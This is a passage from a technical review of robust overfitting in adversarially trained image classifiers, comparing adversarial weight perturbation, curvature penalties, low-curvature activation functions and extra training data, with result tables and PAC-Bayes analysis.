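| RST | 59.53% | 60.05% | 89.69% | 88.25% |

The TRADES row is the strongest evidence for AWP. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 3.1 points and standard accuracy by 0.7, so AWP didn't gain robustness by sacrificing standard accuracy. The robust gain was similar under PGD-20, at 2.9 points, which is evidence against gradient masking. For plain training, the gain was smaller under AutoAttack (1.4 points) than under PGD-20 (2.0 points).

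With RST, the gain was only 0.52 points, about the size of the sampling error on 10,000 test images, and standard accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The gain was probably small because the extra images had already removed much of the overfitting. In the landscape plots, RST gave a flatter minimum than plain training even without AWP.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) obtained similar results in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, where they retrained the same kinds of network as a baseline for their own method. AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.45 points when added to plain training, 2.68 when added to TRADES and 0.09 when added to RST. With RST, it again lowered standard accuracy, this time by 1.9 points. Both groups report the checkpoint that performed best on the test set.

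### Choosing the size and direction of the perturbation

AWP works over a fairly narrow range of γ. On a PreActResNet-18, both plain training and TRADES improved clearly with γ between 0.001 and 0.005, and in a second experiment plain training still gained at 0.01. Smaller values had too little effect on the landscape. At 0.02 the network had the flattest landscape and the smallest gap of any setting tested, but its robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Rice and colleagues saw the same failure with heavy weight penalties. Wu and colleagues report two different values of γ for their main CIFAR-10 result, 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another, with identical accuracies.

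The direction of a weight shift matters even more than its size. Other researchers had already tried shifting the weights randomly during training, so Wu and colleagues compared that with AWP. Random shifts barely raised the adversarial loss until they were as large as the weights (γ = 1), while AWP raised it much more at γ = 0.005. Training with random shifts gave almost no gain in robustness up to γ = 0.3. The loss landscape flattened from γ = 0.6, but such large shifts made the network hard to train and robust accuracy fell.

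A PreActResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, and only a few directions in that weight space raise the loss steeply. A random shift is spread over all directions, so its component along any one of them is about 1/3,300 of its length (3,300 is roughly the square root of 11 million). A gradient step puts far more of its length into the steep directions, so it raises the loss more than a random shift of the same length.

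AWP adds little computation if training already uses ten-step PGD. A plain update needs ten gradients to alter the images and one to change the weights, and AWP needs one more. Wu and colleagues measured about 8% more training time. Taking five or ten steps instead of one to find the worst weights gave almost the same robust accuracy, and alternating repeatedly between images and weights helped only a little.

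The overhead can be much larger in other set-ups. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, trained a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. AWP cut throughput from 5.5 to 3.7 images per second per chip, so training took about 50% longer. Peak memory use rose by 36%.

### The PAC-Bayes argument and its weak steps

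Wu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why AWP should work. They adapted it from *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017), which studied ordinary training using a PAC-Bayes bound. This bound is a guarantee about the average error of a network whose weights contain random noise. To apply it, one first chooses a distribution P over possible weights, called the prior, without looking at the training images. One then trains the network to get weights w and adds random noise u to them.

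Let R(w) be the error rate under attack on new images, and let ρ(w) now stand for the error rate under attack on the n training images. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those images,

$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)] \le \mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)] + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

The KL divergence here measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from the prior. Now let the prior be a Gaussian centred on zero with variance σ² in every direction, and give the noise the same variance. The divergence between two such Gaussians is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). Adding and subtracting ρ(w) then gives

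$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)] \le \rho(w) + \Big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\Big\} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

The term in braces is average-case sharpness. Wu and colleagues next made the noise proportional to the weights by setting σ = α‖w‖. The norm of the weights cancels, and the last term becomes

$$4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{1}{2\alpha^2}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

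This no longer depends on w, so only the training error and the sharpness remain to be minimised. The version above follows Neyshabur and colleagues. The AWP paper prints 1/(2α) here instead of 1/(2α²), and its general form of the bound does not divide the logarithm by n.

The bound also applies to adversarial error, because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including one that is 1 when the attacker succeeds on an image and 0 otherwise. The choice of σ is less sound, because the prior must be independent of the training images and σ = α‖w‖ depends on the trained weights. Fixing a list of σ values in advance would repair this, and would add only a small logarithmic term to the bound. The bound also covers a noisy version of the network rather than the one people would use, and it limits the error rate, whereas AWP minimises cross-entropy.

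The most serious gap is the step from average to worst-case sharpness. Wu and colleagues argue that the average loss over noise can't exceed the maximum, so minimising the maximum controls the bound. That holds only if AWP's search region contains the noise. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, and AWP searches only out to γ‖w‖, so α can be at most about γ/√d. With 11 million weights and γ = 0.005, that is 0.0000015. For 50,000 training images, the last term of the bound is then about 8,400, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. (The misprinted formula gives about 10, which is also useless.) To bring the term below 1, the noise would have to be about 40 times as long as the weight vector, which would ruin any network's predictions.

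So the argument gives a reason to try flat minima, but no guarantee about any network that Wu and colleagues trained. Wang and colleagues describe AWP as "only loosely connected to the bound". Neyshabur and colleagues were themselves wary of relying on sharpness alone. They trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the correctly labelled images perfectly, but the more random labels they had learned, the worse they did on new images. Sharpness tracked this decline poorly, though combining it with the size of the weights worked better.

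*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) has since shown that a generalisation guarantee covering every minimum flatter than some threshold is uninformative if the threshold is too loose. The cut-off depends on the size of the problem. This theoretical result concerns ordinary training.

### Perturbing the weights only for images the network already fits

Yu and colleagues accepted that AWP works but doubted that it works by making networks resistant to weight changes. When they increased the perturbation size, the best robust accuracy rose slightly and then fell sharply. They concluded that large perturbations use up capacity the network needs to resist altered images, and that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting.

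To find out which images mattered, they sorted the altered training images by loss and computed the weight perturbation from one group at a time. Using only low-loss images, which the network already classified fairly well, eliminated robust overfitting. Using only high-loss images did not stop the overfitting and made the network less robust. This suggests that AWP helps by preventing the network from memorising easy images.

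Their method, robust weight perturbation, follows from this. It shifts the weights for up to ten steps, counting only images whose loss is still below a threshold at each step, and stops early if none are left. For CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 18%. A threshold of zero would give plain adversarial training, and an infinite one would give AWP. Early in training most losses exceed 1.7, so the method does little until the network starts to fit its images closely. Later, ten extra gradients per update could nearly double the computation.

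On a PreActResNet-18 under PGD-20, robust weight perturbation reached 58.55% at its best checkpoint and 58.01% at its last, three points above AWP at both. Much of that lead seems to come from the attack. On a WRN-34-10 with plain adversarial training, Yu and colleagues measured the following:

| Method | Standard | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.52% | 55.47% | 55.15% | 52.18% |
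| AWP | 85.67% | 58.57% | 58.46% | 53.63% |
| Robust weight perturbation | 86.86% | 62.87% | 62.87% | 54.61% |

The method's lead over AWP is 4.3 points under PGD-20 but only 1.0 under AutoAttack. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 did not lower robust accuracy further, but replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on differences between class scores cut it to 56.62%. This suggests that the method makes cross-entropy a poor loss for finding adversarial examples, although Yu and colleagues say their results rule out gradient masking.

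Even so, the gain that remains under AutoAttack is a real improvement on early stopping. Robust accuracy was 2.4 points higher than with plain training, with no loss of standard accuracy. Combined with TRADES, the method reached 57.20% under AutoAttack and 86.14% standard accuracy, against 52.64% and 84.42% for TRADES alone. In that combination, its lead over AWP was larger under AutoAttack than under PGD-20.

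### Penalising curvature directly

Wang and colleagues took the opposite course and tried to bring the training method closer to the theory. They started from another PAC-Bayes bound, in which the divergence appears without a square root, so that they could minimise it almost exactly. Averaging the loss over a little Gaussian noise adds an amount proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weights. Their objective is therefore, up to small terms and constants,

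$$\min_{w}\;\rho(w) + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2\rho(w)\big)$$

where σ₀² is the prior's variance and β sets how much the divergence counts. The middle term is an ordinary ℓ2 penalty, and the last one penalises average-case sharpness instead of AWP's worst case.

Computing the full trace is too expensive for a large network, so Wang and colleagues penalise only the top layer's share. For an altered image x′ this has a simple formula:

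$$\|z(x')\|^2 \sum_k s_k(x')\,\big(1-s_k(x')\big)$$

Here z is the list of features fed to the top layer and s_k is the probability the network assigns to class k. The method needs no second search over the weights, and it slowed training by only about 5%. The approximation makes the method match the theory less closely, though Wang and colleagues showed on a small network that penalising only the top layer lowered the whole network's trace nearly as much as penalising every layer.

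They tested the penalty on vision transformers pretrained on a large image dataset. The table gives their ImageNet results under the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

| Network and training method | No flatness penalty | AWP | Trace penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16, plain adversarial training | 39.0% | 39.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B16, TRADES | 39.3% | 38.6% | 41.9% |
| ViT-L16, plain adversarial training | 44.1% | 44.0% | 48.8% |
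| ViT-L16, TRADES | 40.9% | 43.2% | 48.9% |

The trace penalty gained 2.6 to 8.0 points. With plain training on the larger network, it also raised standard accuracy slightly, from 75.4% to 75.8%. AWP clearly helped in only one of the four rows, but it lowered standard accuracy there from 77.8% to 68.5%.

When Wang and colleagues added a million synthetic images to CIFAR-10, neither penalty helped consistently. Across two networks and two training methods, AWP changed robust accuracy by −1.0 to +1.6 points, and the trace penalty changed it by −0.7 to +1.1. Together with the RST results, this suggests that AWP improves robust accuracy little on CIFAR-10 once a network is trained with plenty of extra data.

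Another penalty motivated by PAC-Bayes theory targets correlations between the weights. *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) combined it with TRADES on a WRN-34-10 and reached 54.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, about two points less than Wu and colleagues obtained with TRADES and AWP. The best checkpoints came between epochs 100 and 110, soon after the first learning rate drop, so the method still depended on early stopping.

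### Flatness without adversarial training, and recent successors

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a close relative of AWP used in ordinary training, also minimises the loss at the worst nearby weights but leaves the images unaltered. AWP is in effect SAM applied to the adversarial loss. Comparing SAM with adversarial training helps test whether flatness could provide robustness without altered images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison using AutoAttack with a small ℓ2 radius of 32/255. Robust accuracy was 3.4% for ordinary training, 25.4% for SAM and 57.5% for adversarial training. SAM had the highest standard accuracy of the three, at 78.7%, compared with 64.2% for adversarial training.

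Their analysis of a simple linear classifier shows why SAM provides less robustness than adversarial training. Each input has one robust feature, which an attacker can't flip, and many weak features that an attacker can flip, with average strength η. Adversarial training with radius ε multiplies the classifier's relative reliance on the robust feature by η/(η − ε). SAM with the same radius multiplies it by only about 1 + 2ε²/3. If η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles that reliance and SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. Weight perturbation can therefore supplement adversarial images during training but is a poor replacement for them.

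Wei and colleagues (2025) still named flatness penalties, along with data augmentation, as remedies for robust overfitting, citing AWP and the work of Yu and colleagues. The newest successor to AWP, GRACE, adapts it to large pre-trained models. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) used GRACE to fine-tune CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on ImageNet. GRACE freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. It confines the weight perturbation to matrices of the same kind and allows more complex perturbations in layers where the loss curves more sharply. A further term keeps the model's internal features stable when the images or weights change.

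On ImageNet, GRACE had higher standard accuracy than the most robust earlier method in the comparison, at similar robustness. Its standard accuracy was 74.2%, against 58.2% for the earlier method. Under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, GRACE classified 25.4% of attacked images correctly, against 26.8%.

It is hard to tell how much of that gain comes from weight perturbation. In the test of GRACE's components, adding weight perturbation raised a combined robustness score from 8.2 to 17.2, but the same step introduced altered images, which would raise the score by themselves. In a cleaner comparison, adapting the perturbation to each layer's curvature instead of perturbing all layers alike raised the score from 17.2 to 22.2. Chopra and colleagues did not test whether GRACE prevents robust overfitting or beats an early-stopped version of the same fine-tuning.

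## The case for low-curvature activation functions

A network applies an activation function to each unit's output, and without one it could compute only straight-line relationships. The usual choice is ReLU, which has a sharp bend at zero. Vasu Singla and colleagues argued in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that sharp bends encourage robust overfitting, and that a function with a gentler bend largely prevents it, with no extra training time and no penalty to tune. When they replaced ReLU with the smooth SiLU in a ResNet-18, the robust generalisation gap under PGD-20 shrank from 33 points to 7. But the SiLU network ended training at 48.91% robust accuracy, about two points below the early-stopped ReLU network's 51.06%.

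### Measuring the curvature of an activation function

Singla and colleagues define the curvature of a smooth activation function f as the largest value of its second derivative, f″(x). The smooth functions they tested all have the form x·g(x), where g is an S-shaped curve, so the second derivative is 2g′(x) + x·g″(x). At x = 0 this equals 2g′(0), or twice the slope of g. For SiLU, g is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has slope 1/4 at zero. SiLU's second derivative is largest there, so its curvature is 0.5.

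| Activation function | Formula | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | x·tanh(x) | 2 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | 0.80 |
| Mish | x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)) | 0.64 |
| SiLU | x·sigmoid(x) | 0.5 |
| Parametric Swish | x·sigmoid(βx) | β/2 |

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The second derivative peaks at zero for all of these except Mish, whose peak lies slightly to the left and rounds to the same value.

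ReLU has no second derivative at its kink. Parametric Swish approaches ReLU as β grows, so ReLU's curvature is infinite on this scale. For functions with a kink, Singla and colleagues instead use the change in slope there as an approximate curvature. For LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant k, this is |1 − k|. ReLU is the case k = 0, so it has a value of 1. Curvature values can therefore be compared meaningfully only within the same scale.

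### From activation curvature to the smallest successful attack

The theoretical argument concerns a two-layer network with a single output, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(w₁x), where σ is the activation function. The sign of the output determines the predicted class. Suppose the network correctly gives an image x a negative output, −c. To change the predicted class, an attacker has to raise the output by c.

Near x, the argument approximates the output by a quadratic with gradient g and Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. The smallest alteration δ that changes the class then satisfies

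$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

An upper bound has the same form, and both bounds shrink as ν grows, so an attacker has to change the input less when the output curves upwards more. With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the lower bound is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12.

The activation function enters through the Hessian:

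$$H = w_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(w_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,w_1$$

Here ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication. Every term contains σ″, so with the same weights, an activation function with lower curvature gives a smaller Hessian, and the attacker must make a larger change. Singla and colleagues offer this as intuition and say they do not prove that robustness always rises as curvature falls. They checked one step of this argument on adversarially trained ResNet-18s and found that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was larger for activation functions with higher curvature.

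Low curvature restricts what a network learns only if something else keeps the weights from growing to compensate, such as weight decay, which shrinks them slightly at every update. Parametric Swish, for example, is only a rescaled SiLU, since x·sigmoid(βx) equals SiLU(βx)/β. Multiplying a two-layer Parametric Swish network's first-layer weights by β and dividing its second-layer weights by β therefore gives a SiLU network that computes the same function.

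### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Singla and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 for 200 epochs using PGD-10 and tested it using PGD-20 with five restarts. They held out a tenth of the training images to choose the early-stopped checkpoint.

| Dataset and activation | Robust training, last | Robust test, last | Robust test, early-stopped | Gap, last | Standard, last | Standard, early-stopped |
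|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% | 45.06 | 82.53% | 82.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% | 33.21 | 83.73% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% | 16.14 | 82.81% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10, Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% | 7.82 | 80.05% | 79.96% |
| CIFAR-10, SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% | 7.24 | 80.55% | 80.57% |
| CIFAR-100, LiSHT | 93.58% | 18.62% | 22.48% | 74.96 | 49.12% | 49.13% |
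| CIFAR-100, ReLU | 79.87% | 18.81% | 25.91% | 61.06 | 51.58% | 51.05% |
| CIFAR-100, GELU | 57.96% | 21.56% | 26.33% | 36.40 | 53.67% | 49.50% |
| CIFAR-100, Mish | 39.65% | 24.27% | 25.88% | 15.38 | 53.43% | 48.37% |
| CIFAR-100, SiLU | 37.81% | 24.29% | 25.82% | 13.52 | 52.65% | 52.18% |

On both datasets, the gap narrows steadily from LiSHT to SiLU. SiLU and Mish also nearly eliminate the late decline on CIFAR-10, losing half a point or less after the early-stopped checkpoint. Yet early-stopped ReLU is the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the table, and it beats SiLU's last checkpoint on both robust and standard accuracy.

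There was also little robust overfitting to prevent on CIFAR-10. The ReLU network's robust accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, whereas Wu and colleagues measured a drop of more than eight points in a similar network under PGD-20. Something else in the set-up may already have been limiting the overfitting.

The case for low curvature is stronger on CIFAR-100. ReLU's robust accuracy fell seven points between its early-stopped and last checkpoints, and SiLU's last checkpoint beat ReLU's by 5.5 points. SiLU's last checkpoint was still 1.6 points less robust than early-stopped ReLU, though its standard accuracy was 1.6 points higher. When both networks were stopped early, their robust accuracy was within 0.1 points and SiLU's standard accuracy was 1.1 points higher. SiLU therefore improved slightly on the early-stopped baseline, but only when it was also stopped early.

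Singla and colleagues also compared adversarial loss on CIFAR-10 test images, and SiLU did beat the best early-stopped ReLU checkpoint on that measure. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so a network can lower its loss by making its wrong predictions less confident, without classifying any more images correctly.

### Where the smaller gap comes from

A cleaner test varies β in Parametric Swish, which changes the curvature but keeps the same family of functions. These are last checkpoints on CIFAR-10:

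| β | Curvature | Robust training | Robust test | Gap | Standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.76 | 73.57% |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 | 80.55% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.05 | 83.39% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.08 | 84.48% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.57 | 83.57% |

Robust test accuracy rises by 5.4 points from the lowest curvature to the highest, the opposite of the trend expected from the theoretical argument. Robust training accuracy rises much more, by 42 points, so the gap between the two widens. Low curvature therefore narrows the gap by making the network fit its training images less well, much as a heavy penalty on the weights does.

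The best network in the sweep, β = 10, has the highest curvature and the widest gap, at nearly 39 points. With early stopping, it beat ReLU by 0.33 points of robust accuracy, which is within sampling error, and by 1.24 points of standard accuracy. Despite this gap, it lost less than one point between its early-stopped and last checkpoints.

LeakyReLU gives a similar picture without any smoothness. Again these are last checkpoints:

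| Slope k for negative inputs | Change of slope | Robust training | Robust test | Gap | Standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.74% | 48.71% | 4.03 | 79.56% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 63.06% | 49.62% | 13.44 | 83.56% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 69.64% | 49.34% | 20.30 | 84.21% |
| 0 (ReLU) | 1 | 82.46% | 49.47% | 32.99 | 83.73% |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 85.89% | 48.16% | 37.73 | 83.01% |

ReLU's robust test accuracy is 49.25% in the paper's main table and 49.47% here. The gap varies by 34 points across these networks, but robust test accuracy varies by only 1.5 points. Lower curvature reduces overfitting to the training images without making the network noticeably more robust.

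Curvature alone does not determine the gap either. LiSHT and Parametric Swish with β = 4 both have a curvature of 2, but LiSHT's gap is 12 points wider. LiSHT resembles the absolute value function, with a slope that runs from −1 to 1, while Parametric Swish resembles ReLU, with a slope that runs from 0 to 1. ReLU, the limit of infinite curvature, has a smaller gap than Parametric Swish with β = 10.

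Singla and colleagues also varied the width of a 28-layer wide residual network. With ReLU, robust test error followed the double descent curve that Rice and colleagues had found. With SiLU, it fell steadily as width increased, and a SiLU network with a width factor of 4 did as well as a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, which could save a lot of computation. But these errors were averaged over the last three epochs, by which time the ReLU networks had overfitted. At the largest widths the two functions gave equal errors, and Singla and colleagues concluded that low curvature may not help in very wide networks.

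### Contradictory results with the same activation functions

David Stutz and colleagues, in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tried SiLU, Mish and GELU on a ResNet-18 in the same year and found severe robust overfitting with all three. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 1,000 images:

| Activation function | Robust training, last | Robust test, last | Robust test, early-stopped | Fall |
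|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% | 8.2 |
| SiLU | 94.4% | 40.0% | 46.3% | 6.3 |
| Mish | 94.7% | 40.2% | 46.3% | 6.1 |
| GELU | 96.8% | 38.9% | 43.3% | 4.4 |

The smooth functions reduced the decline. SiLU and Mish also led ReLU by 0.9 points with early stopping, but with so few test images the sampling error is about 1.6 points. The real contradiction is in the training column, where Singla and colleagues found that SiLU made the network fit its training images much less well than ReLU did, while Stutz and colleagues found that it made the network fit them better. The difference in attack can't explain this, because the SiLU network from Stutz and colleagues had an even higher robust training accuracy under PGD-20, at 95.2%.

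The two set-ups differed in several ways:

| Setting | Singla and colleagues | Stutz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Tenfold drops | Epochs 100 and 150 of 200 | Epochs 60, 90 and 120 of 150 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.005, as stated |
| Training attack | PGD-10 | PGD-7 |

Stutz and colleagues varied most of these settings for ReLU, which gives some idea of how much each one matters. Doubling the learning rate to 0.1 lowered robust training accuracy only from 89.3% to 88.5%. Training with 14 attack steps instead of seven raised it to 90.7%. The schedule can matter a great deal, since a single 30-epoch cycle gave only 56.5%. But the two schedules compared here are of the same kind, and both leave 90 to 100 epochs after the first learning-rate drop.

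Weight decay had a clear effect, as a run with a weight decay of 0.005 reached only 76.1% on the training images. The baseline's weight decay is also stated as 0.005, but this is probably a mistake, because the two runs are listed separately and have different results. The mistake hardly matters for the comparison. If the baseline's true value was 0.0005, the two set-ups had the same weight decay. If it was 0.005, we would expect the opposite of what happened, because stronger weight decay makes a network fit its training images less well.

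A more promising explanation is the choice of which parameters receive weight decay. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 1,200 networks for *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They found that how well smooth activation functions performed depended critically on the training settings and the dataset, and that exempting batch normalisation parameters from weight decay was crucial for these functions to work. They chose ReLU for their own design.

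Batch normalisation rescales an activation function's inputs to a standard spread, then multiplies them by a learned factor. Weight decay shrinks that factor. This makes little difference to ReLU, because halving its inputs halves its outputs. But SiLU is almost a straight line close to zero, so shrinking its inputs makes the network closer to linear and less able to fit its training images. The two papers could in principle have got conflicting results because they treated this factor differently. Neither paper tested that difference with SiLU, or any of the other settings, so the cause remains unknown.

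### Smoothness as a rival explanation

In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), a year before the low-curvature paper, Xie, Tan and colleagues gave a different reason for replacing ReLU. They argued that the jump in ReLU's slope from 0 to 1 at its kink makes gradients unreliable. Adversarial training uses gradients both to find the altered images and to update the weights, so unreliable gradients should affect it more than they affect ordinary training.

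They tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, training with a single attack step and testing with PGD-200. The network always computed its outputs with ReLU, but in some runs they calculated gradients as if the activation function were a smooth approximation of ReLU.

| Where the smooth gradient was used | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
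| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using the smooth function for the outputs as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. SiLU did best, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% standard accuracy.

Two further experiments were meant to isolate the effect of smoothness. The ELU function has a slope of 1 above zero and α just below it, so it is smooth at α = 1 and has a kink that grows as α increases from there. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points, whereas a version that stays smooth for every α lost at most half a point. Low curvature would explain these results equally well, because a bigger kink also means a bigger change of slope.

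The other experiment separates the two accounts better. SmoothReLU equals zero for all negative inputs, as ReLU does, but bends smoothly just above zero. Its curvature equals a learned parameter that started at 400, far above the curvature of any smooth function in the low-curvature paper. It still reached 40.3%, 7.3 points more than ReLU. High curvature therefore did no great harm, unless training lowered the parameter enormously.

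Training loss also helps distinguish the two accounts. If better gradients explain the gain, the network should fit its training images better. It did on ImageNet, where using smooth gradients for the weight updates reduced the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. The ImageNet gain therefore looks like better optimisation rather than regularisation. However, Xie and colleagues did not compare this result with that of an early-stopped ReLU network. Doubling the length of ReLU training reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 points, so the baseline may have been past its peak.

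Their results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. They again used a single attack step in training, this time with a ResNet-18, and tested with AutoAttack. Softplus, GELU and SmoothReLU beat ReLU by 0.7 to 2.3 points. SiLU and ELU are also smooth but did clearly worse than ReLU, so smoothness alone is not enough to beat it. SiLU's training error was 4.1 points higher than ReLU's, which agrees with what Singla and colleagues found about how SiLU affects training.

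### Later tests favour higher curvature

Gowal and colleagues compared activation functions on a WRN-28-10 with early stopping, using the same strong attacks as in their other experiments. SiLU beat ReLU by 0.8 points of robust accuracy without extra data and by 1.13 points with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images. Both gains are well above the run-to-run variation in their baseline, so they are probably real. Adding the extra images changed the ranking of the other functions, and the researchers found no general benefit from smoothness.

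Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, obtained nearly the opposite result on the same type of network. They added six million images from a generative model to CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack:

| Activation function | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softplus | 49.14% |
| SiLU | 55.10% |
| ReLU | 59.27% |
| SiLU with learned curvature | 60.37% |
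| Softplus with learned curvature | 60.94% |
| Shifted SiLU with learned curvature | 61.96% |

Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), has a curvature of only 0.25. Letting the network learn a single curvature value, shared by all its layers, improved Softplus by almost 12 points and SiLU by more than five. The shifted version adds a second learned value that lets it give positive outputs for large negative inputs. Dai and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a better fit to the training data. That makes sense with six million extra images, because a network then has less need for a regulariser that limits its fit.

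The newest and most direct test is in Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They built three families of smooth functions, including Parametric Swish and a rescaled Softplus, that all approach ReLU as a parameter grows, and varied the parameter from 1 to 50. The families differed widely in robust accuracy under AutoAttack when compared at the same parameter value, but had nearly the same accuracy when compared at the same curvature, as long as it stayed below 15. Curvature itself therefore seems to matter, at least among functions with the same overall shape.

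The best curvature was between 4 and 10, well above that of SiLU. The same range came out best on ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and with three training methods, including TRADES. The following results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with extra data augmentation:

| Activation function | Curvature | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack |
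|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Parametric Swish | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

Parametric Swish beat ReLU by 3.4 points of robust accuracy and 2.0 points of standard accuracy, so it did not trade one for the other. Each figure comes from a single run, but the other two families reached 54.57% and 54.49% at the same curvature, so the lead is probably not due to a lucky run. The comparison gives only one checkpoint per network, so it doesn't show how much of the lead would remain over an early-stopped ReLU network. (The paper gives Mish's curvature as 0.362, which can't be right because the second derivative at zero is already 0.64.)

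Yu, Su and Zhu use flatness to explain the optimum. They argue that too little curvature makes a network nearly linear, while too much makes the loss sharper as a function of the weights. They found the smallest second derivatives of the loss in the same range of 4 to 10. But they measured them on networks trained without adversarial images, and such measurements depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Stutz and colleagues used measures that allow for rescaling and got mixed results for SiLU. Its adversarial loss rose more than ReLU's when they moved the weights in random directions (1.71 against 1.21), but less when they moved them in the worst direction (4.20 against 6.48).

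## The case for more training data

Weight perturbation and low-curvature activation functions are ways to get more robustness out of the same 50,000 training images. A simpler view is that adversarially trained networks overfit because 50,000 images are too few. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 and compared the result with an early-stopped WRN-28-10. Robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 54.1% to 62.5%, and standard accuracy from 84.5% to 89.7%. However, the network trained with the added images had eleven times as much data, so it is debatable whether this counts as beating early stopping.

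### Why robustness may need more examples

The argument for more data began two years before Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network that fitted the attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. They suspected a shortage of data, and calculated how large such a shortage can be in a model simple enough to solve.

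In their model, a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian around yθ:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}$$

The learner doesn't know θ, whose entries have a typical size of 1, and the noise σ is much larger than 1 when d is large. Even so, one labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. The learner sets w = yx from that example and classifies each new x by the sign of w·x, with at most 1% error.

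Against an attacker who can change every entry by ε, the learner needs more. Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging n examples gives a robust error of at most 1% if

$$n \ge c_1\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for ε up to 1/4 (below a certain very small ε, one example is still enough). They also proved that no learning algorithm of any kind does appreciably better than guessing under attack if

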